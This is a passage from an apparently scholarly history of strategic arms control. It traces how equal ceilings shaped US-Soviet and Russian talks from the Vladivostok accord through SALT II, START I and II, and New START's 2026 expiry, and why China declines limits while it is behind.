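In the State Department's account, they discussed another trade the next morning, in which Ford would ban bomber missiles with a range above 3,000 kilometres if Brezhnev limited MIRVed heavy missiles to 200. Dobrynin argued for it, telling his colleagues that the Soviet Union would not want more than 200 anyway. Brezhnev and Gromyko wanted to keep the right to exceed that number, just as Ford wanted a right to 2,400 launchers that his planners did not need. The two sides adopted neither restriction,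 and each bomber missile with a range over 600 kilometres would count as one launcher within the 2,400.

Schlesinger was satisfied at first. He regretted that the accord did not limit throw-weight, but said it "does not permit them to outclass us", because the United States could build larger missiles if it had to. He also noted that the Soviet programme could have gone beyond 2,400 without an agreement. The Gerald R. Ford Foundation's *Salt II Discussions with USSR* quotes Ford's belief that the two countries would sign a treaty once technicians had "ironed out the few remaining problems".

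### Cruise missiles and the Backfire

Those problems took more than four years to resolve. By November 1975 the delegations had a joint draft text, which the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library holds. American officials thought even the definition of a heavy missile and the checking of MIRVs were negotiable, but two weapons proved harder to settle.

One was the cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead. It flies through the atmosphere under its own power, unlike a ballistic missile, which coasts through space after its rocket burns out. Whether the Vladivostok accord covered cruise missiles depended on the word "ballistic". Ford had opened the second day by offering to count "any ballistic missile" carried by an aircraft, but Brezhnev's summary at the end referred only to "missiles", and nobody corrected him. The American side later maintained that the rule covered only ballistic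 missiles, while the Soviet side read it as covering all missiles.

In August 1975 Dobrynin complained to Kissinger that the American reading would give the United States "11,000 free warheads", the number that 550 bombers could carry at 20 missiles each. The Soviet Union had no comparable programme. Dobrynin said the Politburo had hoped to ask the next party congress for large cuts in military spending, but would now need more money for air defences and for cruise missiles of its own.

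So the Soviet Union pressed for limits on a weapon in which it was badly behind. In October 1973 it had similarly proposed banning long-range missiles on bombers and a new generation of missile submarines. A trailing state has reason to want limits on a technology that its rival has not yet deployed, because they would stop a gap from opening. But Moscow had refused in 1964 and again in 1973 to freeze a gap that already existed.

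The other dispute was over a new Soviet bomber, the Tu-22M, which Americans called the Backfire. The United States wanted to count it as a heavy bomber because it might be able to reach American territory. Soviet officials insisted it was a medium-range aircraft for use in Europe and Asia, and they resented that the Americans refused to believe them.

Washington judged the Backfire by its range, as Moscow had earlier judged American aircraft in Europe, while Moscow adopted the old American argument that aircraft should be judged by their purpose. In 1975 Kissinger considered letting the Soviet Union keep 300 Backfires outside the agreement, in exchange for American sea-launched cruise missiles and medium bombers. The issue was still unsettled when Ford left office in January 1977.

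### Moscow rejects deeper cuts

The new president, Jimmy Carter, wanted lower numbers than Ford had accepted. Carter described this as "wiping the slate clean of the packages Kissinger put forward", according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume of SALT II documents. In March 1977 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance took two proposals to Moscow. The main one added significant reductions and restrictions on new weapons to the Vladivostok terms. The alternative stayed close to the Vladivostok terms and postponed the Backfire and cruise missiles to a later round.

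The Soviet government rejected both proposals. It said that neither fitted its understanding of the Vladivostok accord, according to an official negotiating history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Brezhnev had made concessions to get that accord and was unwilling to discard it just because the United States had a new president.

He also had military reasons to refuse. An equal ceiling requires the side with more weapons to cut more. Based on the totals both countries declared in 1979, an illustrative ceiling of 2,000 would have required the Soviet Union to scrap 504 delivery vehicles and the United States 283. Carter's alternative avoided such cuts, but it would have left American cruise missiles unrestricted for the time being. If deep cuts had been the only obstacle, Moscow should have found the alternative easier to accept.

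This episode suggests that parity was not sufficient for agreement. In 1977 the Soviet Union was ahead in launchers and well on its way to catching up in MIRVs, yet it turned down equal reductions. But it returned to the talks, and within months the two governments had agreed on a three-part framework: a treaty based on Vladivostok that would last through 1985, a protocol that would deal with the most disputed weapons for about three years, and a statement of principles that would guide the next round.

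### The limits in SALT II

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Its preamble adopted the Soviet phrase "equality and equal security", while its numbers were the equal aggregates that Jackson and the Pentagon had wanted. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives the full text, including four ceilings that fit inside one another:

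- 2,400 delivery vehicles of all kinds, falling to 2,250 during 1981;
- within that total, 1,320 MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles;
- within the 1,320, no more than 1,200 MIRVed missiles;
- within the 1,200, no more than 820 MIRVed ICBMs.

A country that deployed the maximum of 820 MIRVed ICBMs could also have 380 MIRVed submarine missiles and 120 bombers with cruise missiles. The other 930 places under the overall ceiling of 2,250 would be for single-warhead missiles and ordinary bombers. A country could give up places in a more tightly limited category to have more in a less limited one, but not the reverse. This favoured submarine missiles over ICBMs, which were more dangerous in a first strike because they were more accurate and more vulnerable.

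Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, so the treaty based its counting rule on tests, which each side could observe. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. If a type of launcher had held or fired such a missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher of MIRVed missiles. Most of the burden fell on the Soviet Union, which had tested three of its new ICBMs, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, with both single and multiple warheads. The treaty even counted every ICBM launcher in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as a launcher of MIRVed missiles.

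The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each existing type of ICBM at the highest number already tested on it: four on the SS-17, six on the SS-19 and ten on the SS-18. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven but promised to keep deploying it with no more than three. Each side could introduce one new type of light ICBM with up to ten warheads, and submarine missiles could carry up to fourteen. The treaty also barred lighter warheads on existing multiple-warhead ICBMs, which made it harder to prepare for a rapid increase in warheads later.

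SALT I did not define a "heavy" ICBM. SALT II defined it as one that exceeded the SS-19, the largest light missile then in service, in launch-weight or throw-weight. It banned new fixed launchers for heavy missiles and the conversion of light launchers into heavy ones, which froze modern heavy missiles at their existing numbers of 308 for the Soviet Union and none for the United States. It also tightened the 1972 silo rule by limiting increases in a silo's internal volume to 32 percent, about what a 15 percent increase in diameter alone would produce (1.15² ≈ 1.32).

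The rules for cruise missiles were a compromise. A bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted once under the 1,320 ceiling, however many it carried. Existing types of bomber could carry up to 20, and the average across each side's cruise-missile bombers could not exceed 28. Under SALT II, 120 bombers with 20 missiles each took up 120 places, whereas the Soviet reading of Vladivostok, which counted each missile, would have had them fill all 2,400. In return, the protocol banned deploying long-range cruise missiles on land and at sea until the end of 1981, but allowed tests.

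The Backfire stayed outside the ceilings. Two days before the signing, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the aircraft was a medium-range bomber, that the Soviet Union would not give it the ability to strike the United States, and that production would not increase. He confirmed a maximum of 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the agreement on the basis of these commitments. At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could build about 195 more Backfires before the treaty expired.

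### Who had to cut and who had room

For the first time, both governments declared their own totals. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces the figures for the day of the signing:

| Weapons on 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| of which for MIRVed missiles | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of which for MIRVed missiles | 496 | 144 |
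| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| of which with long-range cruise missiles | 3 | 0 |
| **All delivery vehicles** | **2,283** | **2,504** |

Setting these totals against the ceilings gives very different results for the two sides:

| Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 delivery vehicles | Room for 117 | Must cut 104 |
| 2,250 delivery vehicles | Must cut 33 | Must cut 254 |
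| 1,320 MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers | Room for 271 | Room for 568 |
| 1,200 MIRVed missiles | Room for 154 | Room for 448 |
| 820 MIRVed ICBMs | Room for 270 | Room for 212 |

The Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 10 percent of its delivery vehicles and the United States about 1.4 percent. The American cut would have been easy because the treaty also counted bombers in storage. Counting 300 Backfires as heavy bombers would have raised the Soviet cut from 254 vehicles to 554, which helps explain why Moscow fought so hard to exclude them from the count.

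Under the MIRV ceilings, by contrast, the Soviet Union could add almost three times as many MIRVed missiles as the United States. The American allowance was also tighter than the last row of the table implies, because adding 270 MIRVed ICBMs would have required retiring 116 MIRVed submarine missiles to stay within the 1,200 ceiling. The United States had more freedom with bombers. If it kept its 1,046 MIRVed missiles, it could have 274 bombers carrying up to 20 cruise missiles each, or 5,480 in total.

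The Soviet Union gave up old launchers and kept the right to modernise, while the United States accepted Soviet growth in MIRVs and kept its advantage in bombers. Kissinger had preferred offsetting inequalities of this kind, and the equal ceilings made them easier to defend in public.

### The dispute over throw-weight

Critics objected that the two sides' equal numbers of launchers could deliver very unequal payloads. The 308 Soviet heavy missiles had the throw-weight of about 2,460 Minuteman IIIs, by the factor of eight that Schlesinger used, and the United States had only 550 Minuteman IIIs. The treaty also let only the Soviet Union keep modern heavy missiles, though the Joint Chiefs had asked in 1973 for an equal right to them.

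Critics feared an attack on American silos. Aiming two warheads at each of the 1,054 American ICBM launchers would take 2,108 warheads, and the 308 Soviet SS-18s could carry 3,080, at ten apiece. The Soviet Union would still have 972 warheads on its SS-18s, as well as the rest of its force. In 1974 Schlesinger had told the National Security Council that, with enough accurate warheads, such an attack could leave only about 100 Minuteman missiles.

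A panel of Pentagon and arms control officials concluded in September 1973 that equal ceilings were political options that would not ensure the survival of ICBMs. *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, an essay on the SALT debate, reported that sceptics wanted the United States to answer the new Soviet missiles by increasing its own programmes if agreements could not secure essential equivalence and stability in a crisis.

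One reply was that the attack would not disarm the United States. Half of its missile submarines were normally at sea. If they carried half of the 496 MIRVed missiles, at about ten warheads each, some 2,480 warheads would survive a Soviet attack that destroyed every silo, bomber base and port. In 1973 Kissinger had asked, "What difference does it make if the ICBMs are vulnerable?" In 1972 the Joint Chiefs had called a successful strike on Minuteman "extremely difficult, if not impossible", but they were judging the SS-9, and the SS-18 was more capable.

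Schlesinger accepted that the submarines would deter an all-out attack, but he worried about what a president could do short of that. Crews could retarget Minuteman missiles quickly and aim them precisely, which made the missiles the main force for a limited strike on military targets. A president who had lost them might have to choose between doing nothing and attacking Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return. The disagreement was therefore about whether the United States needed options for a limited nuclear war, which counting weapons could not settle. People who thought a limited war would quickly become a general one had little reason to worry about throw-weight.

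Another reply was that throw-weight was only one measure. After Vladivostok, Jan Lodal of the National Security Council staff pointed out in a draft fact sheet that the United States led in accuracy, warheads and bombers. The United States had also chosen to build small missiles, and the treaty let it build a new one as large as the SS-19, with ten warheads. But the American lead in accuracy would shrink as Soviet guidance improved, while the treaty would preserve the Soviet lead in heavy missiles.

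Defenders could also argue that warhead limits made throw-weight less important. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly attacked this claim in *browns deceit on warhead limits*. She challenged an official to find the provision behind Defence Secretary Harold Brown's statement that SALT II limited the warheads the Soviet Union could aim at American forces. The official could not cite one and told her that the limit followed from several provisions taken together.

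Both had a point, because SALT II limited the Soviet threat to American silos without removing it. The treaty set no total for warheads, but multiplying its limits on missiles by its limits on warheads per missile gives one for MIRVed ICBMs. With its existing missiles, the Soviet Union could have 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each and 512 SS-19s with six, for a total of 6,152. Replacing all the SS-19s with a new ten-warhead missile would raise the total to 8,200. These totals are far above the 2,108 needed for the attack on American silos. Without the limits on warheads per missile, though, every extra warhead on each SS-18 would have added 308 to the Soviet total.

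Views of the balance changed with the political mood as well as with the weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) notes that Kissinger dismissed strategic superiority as meaningless in 1974, just after negotiating with Moscow. By 1979 he thought American superiority had been valuable and worried about the approaching Soviet superiority.

### Why the Senate never voted

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June 1979. Ratification needed 67 votes if all 100 senators voted, so 34 opponents could defeat it. Nineteen senators signed a letter expressing serious concerns, and Jackson remained a critic. Equal aggregates had met the demand in Jackson's amendment, at least for launchers, but by then the debate was about throw-weight, heavy missiles and the Backfire.

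In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay consideration of the SALT II treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. The invasion explains the timing, but nobody can know whether the treaty would have passed otherwise. Its failure is poor evidence about Soviet terms, since Brezhnev had signed it and ratification stalled on the American side.

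Both governments nonetheless promised to observe the treaty as long as the other did. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan said he would not undercut it. In 1984 and 1985 he accused the Soviet Union of violations, and in May 1986, five months after the treaty would have expired, he announced its limits would no longer guide American decisions about strategic forces. The schedule for dismantling weapons depended on the treaty's entry into force, so the Soviet Union was never legally obliged to scrap the 254 delivery vehicles.

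## 1982–1993: START and its counting rules

The SALT treaties limited launchers, so both countries put more warheads on each one. Norris and Cochran (1990) calculated in *Making A Virtue of Necessity* that the two arsenals had together grown by more than 13,000 strategic warheads since 1972. The Washington Post's *START Treaty Will impose First Numerical Limits on Warheads* (1990) quotes the chief American negotiator, Richard Burt, complaining that the earlier agreements "actually permitted both sides to build up their arms".

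In May 1982, President Reagan, a critic of SALT II, proposed that each side cut its ballistic-missile warheads by at least a third, from about 7,500 to 5,000, and keep no more than half of the remainder on ICBMs. The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) opened that summer.

Counting warheads raised the problem of unequal forces again, because the two countries kept their warheads on different weapons. In *Negotiating Primacy*, James Cameron (2025) cites American estimates of how each side divided its missile warheads in 1980. The bomber shares below are what remains after subtracting the missile shares.

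| Share of strategic warheads, 1980 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 24% | 75% |
| Submarine missiles | 50% | 20% |
| Bombers | 26% | 5% |

If each side had 7,500 missile warheads divided in these proportions, the Soviet Union had about 5,900 on ICBMs and the United States about 2,400. A common limit of 2,500 ICBM warheads would have removed about 3,400 Soviet warheads and no American ones. Reagan also left bombers, where the United States was ahead, for a later phase.

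Brezhnev called the plan one-sided. His negotiators proposed a ceiling of 1,800 delivery vehicles, of which 1,120 could carry MIRVs, and a ban on cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. As in the 1970s, Moscow wanted to stop a technology in which it lagged. The Soviet delegation walked out in December 1983, and the talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

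### The limits of 1991

President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* text gave both sides seven years to come down to the same ceilings. The table compares the main ceilings with Norris and Cochran's estimates for 1990 and the long-standing Soviet total of 308 heavy missiles.

| Ceiling for each side | United States in 1990 | Soviet Union in 1990 |
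|---|---|---|
| 1,600 delivery vehicles | 1,847 | 2,448 |
| 6,000 counted warheads | About 12,000 real ones | About 11,300 real ones |
| 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles | About 7,500 | About 10,100 |
| 1,540 warheads on 154 heavy missiles | None | 3,080 on 308 missiles |

The treaty also capped warheads on mobile ICBMs at 1,100 and the combined throw-weight of each side's missiles at 3,600 metric tons.

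SALT II had let each side choose much of its own mix of weapons within equal totals. START I also set equal limits, but several of its sublimits affected only the Soviet Union. The United States had no heavy missiles, and it chose not to deploy mobile ones after the signing, as the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* notes. During the talks, American officials had observed that U.S. throw-weight was already below the level they were demanding.

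An internal Soviet analysis concluded that the sublimits Washington wanted would require an expensive rebuilding of Soviet forces but leave the structure of American forces unchanged. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed, telling Reagan in 1987, "We want to affect their force structure."

The heavy-missile sublimit did the most to address the old American fear for the Minuteman force, because the SS-18s alone could no longer supply the 2,108 warheads needed to aim two at every American silo. The remaining SS-18s would still have been a large part of the Soviet force. Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation from 1989, gives the missile's throw-weight as 7.6 tons in his account, *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. At that figure, 154 of them would have used about a third of the throw-weight ceiling.

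The counting rule for missiles was fairly strict. The two governments assigned each existing type a number of warheads, and neither could deploy a missile with more than that number. A new type normally counted at the highest number of warheads its owner had released in a test. If the missile's bus made the maneuvers for releasing a warhead without releasing one, that counted as a release.

For most new types, the warhead count also could not be lower than 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of its lightest tested warhead, rounded down. A missile that could deliver 2,100 kilograms and carried 100-kilogram warheads would count as carrying at least eight, even if its owner had tested it with only three. This made it harder to build a large missile, declare a few warheads and add more later.

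Since satellites could not count warheads, the treaty let inspectors examine deployed missiles and continuously monitor the plants that assembled mobile missiles. Moscow had refused factory inspectors in 1964 but now accepted them together with large cuts, which fits Dobrynin's old rule of no inspection without disarmament. But Gorbachev had changed so much else in Soviet policy that the cuts may not have been why Moscow accepted the inspectors.

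### How a bomber counted

The rules for bombers were much looser. They worked as follows:

1. Every heavy bomber with nuclear weapons counted as one delivery vehicle.
2. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs and short-range missiles it carried.
3. A bomber equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads if it was American and eight if it was Soviet.
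4. Those numbers applied to the first 150 American and the first 180 Soviet cruise-missile bombers. Any beyond that counted at the number of cruise missiles they were really equipped to carry.

"Long-range" meant more than 600 kilometres, the distance at which Soviet interceptor aircraft could engage a bomber. Washington first asked for 1,500 kilometres, then 1,000, then 800, partly to exempt a new missile called Tacit Rainbow. By Nazarkin's account, Soviet ministers refused to go above 600, and US Secretary of State James Baker gave way in May 1990 after promising that Tacit Rainbow would never carry a nuclear warhead.

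The treaty allowed up to 20 cruise missiles on an American cruise-missile bomber and 16 on a Soviet one, but counted each bomber at half its maximum load. If both sides used their full quotas, American bombers could carry 3,000 cruise missiles that counted as 1,500, and Soviet bombers 2,880 that counted as 1,440.

Soviet negotiators wanted to count every bomber at its full capacity, while the Americans first proposed counting six warheads for each. Nazarkin attributes the final difference between the two countries to geography. American bombers could refuel at bases near Soviet territory, but Soviet bombers had no such bases near the United States. They had to carry fewer weapons to carry more fuel, and each extra cruise missile cut their range by about 700 kilometres. Nazarkin remembers the quota as 150 bombers for both sides, but the treaty gives the Soviet Union 180.

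The rule for other bombers had a much larger effect on the balance. Suppose two forces each count as 6,000 warheads, 4,900 of them on missiles. Force A has 100 American cruise-missile bombers and 100 other bombers. Force B has 135 Soviet cruise-missile bombers and 20 others. Each cruise-missile bomber carries its maximum load, and every other bomber carries 20 weapons.

| | Force A, counted | Force A, real | Force B, counted | Force B, real |
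|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warheads | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| On cruise-missile bombers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,080 | 2,160 |
| On other bombers | 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 400 |
| **Total** | **6,000** | **8,900** | **6,000** | **7,460** |

Force A has 1,440 more real weapons than Force B. Force B has slightly more cruise missiles, so the whole lead comes from Force A's 80 additional bombers that count as one warhead each. A country with few bombers of any kind could not reach the limit of 6,000 counted warheads, because only bombers could account for the 1,100 allowed above the missile ceiling.

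Forecasts of the real totals all put the United States ahead. They differed mainly because nobody knew how many bombers and cruise missiles each side would buy. An internal Soviet analysis expected 8,336 American warheads and 7,380 Soviet ones. Norris and Cochran expected about 9,000 American and 7,000 Soviet warheads, and some American officials thought their own total could reach 9,500. Robert Reischauer (1991), the director of the Congressional Budget Office, told a Senate committee that the 6,000 limit would let the United States keep more than 10,000.

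Nazarkin calls the one-warhead rule the biggest concession the Soviet side made. Gorbachev's negotiators accepted it at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, and Crowe later admitted that he was not sure he could explain why they did. The military argument for the rule was that slow bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack and that START did not limit the air defences they would face. But that argument would have justified a moderate discount, and the rule could count 20 weapons as one.

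Moscow did get some things it wanted. Washington dropped its demand for a ban on mobile ICBMs, which the Soviet Union needed because its silos were becoming vulnerable. Washington also raised the number of warheads it proposed to count for each cruise-missile bomber from six to ten, and promised in a declaration outside the treaty to deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea. None of these concessions met the condition Gorbachev had set at Reykjavik, where he offered to halve the heavy missiles and accept the 6,000 ceiling in return for limits on American missile defence.

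### Missile defence and the language of stability

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for missile defences based partly in space. Soviet leaders feared it would shield the United States from retaliation after an American first strike, so they refused to cut offensive weapons without new limits on defences. Nazarkin points out that the two sides had swapped positions since the 1960s, when American officials pressed for limits on defences.

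At Reykjavik Gorbachev asked for a promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years and a rule confining SDI research to the laboratory. In Nazarkin's account, the American side would promise ten years only if both countries eliminated all their ballistic missiles, but not their bombers, by the end of that period. Gorbachev refused. The limit of zero missiles was the same for both sides, but it would have abolished the main Soviet weapon and left the United States its lead in bombers.

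Nazarkin thought it was legally awkward to make one treaty depend on a pledge not to leave another, and that this condition was blocking the talks. In February 1986 he suggested to the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that Moscow instead declare that it would leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. Shevardnadze took notes and said nothing. Shevardnadze adopted this approach at a meeting in Wyoming in September 1989, and the Soviet Union made the declaration before signing START.

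The Soviet Union received no new limits on defences in return for dropping the link. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia did not withdraw from START I, though it had claimed the right to do so. Nazarkin concludes that the Soviets tended to overestimate what American defences could do. If he is right, dropping the link gave up less than it seemed to at the time and is weaker evidence of Soviet desperation.

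Cameron sees it as part of a pattern in which the Reagan administration kept the term "strategic stability" but applied it selectively. The American theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described strategic stability in 1961 as a situation in which neither side has much to gain by striking first. Arms control should therefore limit accurate weapons and missile defences on both sides and encourage weapons that can survive an attack. Reagan officials called Soviet heavy missiles destabilising but presented the new Trident II missile, cruise missiles and SDI as stabilising, although all three could help an American first strike.

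A popular American movement for a nuclear freeze was threatening the Reagan administration's weapons programmes, so in April 1982 Secretary of State Alexander Haig urged Reagan to make an arms control proposal that would put him "on the side of the Angels".

Cameron compares the two sides' positions in 1985 with the 1991 treaty on five issues. The United States prevailed on missile defence, heavy missiles and air-launched cruise missiles, and the compromise on sea-launched cruise missiles favoured it. The Soviet Union won only the right to mobile ICBMs, and had to accept rules on where they could move. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, saw the same pattern in 1988, when he accused Washington of using "legal instruments to achieve military superiority over the USSR".

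Mobile missiles are Cameron's best evidence. They are hard to find and destroy, so by Schelling and Halperin's test both sides should have welcomed them. American officials admitted privately that mobile missiles were potentially much more survivable than silo-based ones, but still objected to the Soviet ones because the United States had "no ability to effectively target" them. The targeting objection only makes sense for a government that wants to be able to destroy its rival's missiles, though public worries about verification were also genuine.

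The case is weaker for heavy missiles. The SS-18 threatened American silos and was an easy target, so a Soviet leader in a crisis would have had a strong reason to fire it early. Cutting it therefore met Schelling and Halperin's test as well as the American one, and experts in the Soviet Foreign Ministry wanted to move away from such missiles for much the same reason. Cameron concludes that the United States won because it could hold out longer than a Soviet Union whose economy was failing, and he does not think the concept decided the outcome.

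### Equal limits for a state in decline

START I appears to fit the parity thesis well. The Soviet Union had signed limits on launchers when it had roughly as many as the United States. By 1990 it had 94 percent as many strategic warheads as the United States, and in 1991 it signed limits on warheads.

But the two sides had been about level in missile warheads in 1982, when Moscow rejected Reagan's first proposal. Norris and Cochran also forecast that the treaty Moscow eventually signed would take it further from parity, from 94 percent of the American total to 78 percent. A government that insisted on equal numbers of warheads should have refused it.

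Gorbachev did not insist on that. In May 1987 he told the Politburo that strategic parity meant "a reliable guarantee of the defense of our country", because no enemy would attack if it expected unacceptable retaliation. He added that if the Soviet Union started matching rifle for rifle, it could forget about building socialism. Parity in this sense meant assured retaliation, which the Soviet Union had long possessed. It can explain why Gorbachev felt safe accepting unequal results, but not why his predecessors refused them.

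Gorbachev applied the same reasoning to shorter-range weapons. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By Morriss's figures, the Soviet Union gave up more than 1,400 warheads and the United States about 400. Nazarkin recalls great indignation in the Soviet military.

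The exchange looks less lopsided under the old Soviet definition of "strategic", because the American missiles in Europe could hit the Soviet Union, while the Soviet missiles facing them could not hit the United States. By that definition, the treaty removed 400 American strategic warheads and no Soviet ones. Moscow had complained about American forward-based systems since 1969, and this was the first treaty to eliminate any of them.

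The economy put growing pressure on Gorbachev. In February 1988 he conceded that the Soviet Union could not solve the problems of his reforms without a significant cut in military spending. By the summer of 1991 he was hoping for Western financial aid from the G7 meeting in London. According to Cameron, this hope was why Gorbachev hurried to settle the last START disputes.

Gorbachev had to overrule opponents at home to get the treaty. Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party secretary responsible for defence, tried repeatedly to stop the talks. In April 1990 he cited an American newspaper article about Soviet concessions as proof that START served only the United States. In August 1991, three weeks after the signing, he took part in the failed coup against Gorbachev.

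Some Soviet planners were also preparing for the possible loss of territory. In October 1990 their negotiators insisted on the right to replace any heavy-missile silos they destroyed with new ones. When Burt asked why, Nazarkin mentioned earthquakes and "internal political processes". Burt asked whether he meant Kazakhstan, where 104 of the SS-18s were based, and Nazarkin nodded. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. This left its strategic weapons in four states, all of which joined START I through the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*. The treaty took effect in December 1994.

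An equal ceiling appeals to a state in this position because the state will have to scrap weapons anyway, and the treaty makes its rival scrap some too. In terms of the earlier formula, the balance it can expect without a limit gets worse every year, while the cost of keeping up becomes harder to bear. Even a poor limit may then be better than none. Japan had reasoned this way in 1922.

Norris and Cochran's analysis gives this idea some support. They thought neither country could afford its existing strategic forces on its expected budget, and that most of the weapons each would retire under START were due to be retired anyway. But the Soviet Union would have to retire more weapons than the United States, including some newer ones.

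START I did little to reduce the American arsenal, however. Reischauer put the American total at about 12,900 strategic warheads in early 1991. The administration planned to reduce it to 11,500 even without the treaty, and he estimated that complying would bring it to 10,500. The treaty therefore accounted for a cut of about 1,000 warheads, less than a tenth of the planned force.

The negotiations may have had a larger effect before the signing. In January 1990 the administration wanted 132 B-2 bombers and at least 23 Trident submarines. By September 1991 it planned for 75 bombers and 18 submarines. Reischauer thought progress in the talks might have made these cuts possible, but budget pressure could also explain some of them.

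Soviet motives were mixed as well. Gorbachev wanted to avoid "another round of the arms race", which is close to wanting a ceiling his country could afford. The Soviet Air Force supported generous rules for cruise-missile bombers from 1987 because it expected to build many more such bombers. By late 1991 it saw that the money would not come and turned against the treaty.

START II, which Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed in January 1993, would have restrained the United States far more. It would have limited each side to 3,500 warheads by 2003, about a third of the American force that Reischauer expected under START I. It would also have largely ended the bomber discount, as Norris and Cochran had urged.

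In exchange, Russia agreed to give up all its land-based missiles with MIRVs, including the last SS-18s. The United States would give up its own but could keep MIRVs on its submarines, which could carry up to 1,750 warheads. To replace the SS-18s' warheads without using MIRVs, Russia would have needed ten new missiles for each SS-18 it scrapped, or 1,540 in all. It didn't need to replace every warhead, but it could hardly afford to replace even half. The treaty set an equal ceiling for both sides but banned the cheapest way for Russia to reach it.

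START II never took effect. President Vladimir Putin renounced it in 2002, after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. That year he also signed the Moscow Treaty, which set a lower ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads for each side but did not ban MIRVs on land. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia eliminated many of its missiles and submarines under that treaty but kept almost 150 land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Putin said he objected to START II because of missile defence, so his decision does not show that the MIRV ban alone was unacceptable. But the Moscow Treaty suited a poorer Russia better, because it held the United States to the same total without making Russia rebuild its forces to reach it.

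## 2010–2026: China declines nuclear limits while it is behind

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic forces, was signed by Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev in April 2010 and again set equal ceilings. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads, with every bomber counted as one, on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Each could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. The treaty left out China, whose force was far smaller. Since 2019 the United States has asked China to join three-way limits, and China has refused, much as the Soviet Union refused the freeze of 1964.

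### The end of New START

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023, but his government promised to stay within the ceilings. He later offered to keep to them after the treaty expired, while the two sides negotiated. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Donald Trump turned him down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

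Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September, DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) quoted the Kremlin's spokesman complaining that negotiations had not begun, and they still had not by December. Moscow has its own demand about third countries. RT en Español's *El mundo lleva meses en un vacío nuclear* (2026), from Russian state media, reports that it wants NATO's combined arsenals taken into account, which is close to the old Soviet claim to equal security.

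The United States and Russia were near parity when their limits lapsed, and Russia was willing to keep them. The United States objected that a bilateral treaty did not limit China, which was expanding its arsenal quickly.

### Six to one again

The best figures for comparing the three countries are their military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, gives estimates for January 2026.

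| January 2026 | Warheads in military stockpile | Ratio to China |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 4,400 | 7.1 to 1 |
| United States | About 3,700 | 6.0 to 1 |
| China | About 620 | |

The American figure here, some 3,700 warheads, is the combined American and Russian total minus the Russian figure. Kristensen and Korda put the world total at about 9,745 and the two countries' share at 83 percent, or about 8,100. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command gave a slightly higher Russian figure, about 4,600. Some published totals are larger because they include retired weapons, such as the 5,459 Russian and 5,177 American warheads that Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

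A freeze on stockpiles would preserve a six-to-one American lead over China. The Soviet Union refused the same ratio in 1964, although that ratio was for delivery vehicles rather than warheads.

China's Foreign Ministry ruled out joining three-way negotiations in May 2019. In June 2020 the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, invited China to talks with Russia in Vienna, but China did not attend. A month later Fu Cong, who ran the ministry's arms control department, said that China would join the next day if the United States came down to China's level, and that he knew this would not happen. China had about 290 warheads in 2019, so the United States would have had to scrap more than nine-tenths of its stockpile. Like Gromyko's nuclear umbrella, Fu's condition set an equal ceiling so low that the leading state was certain to reject it.

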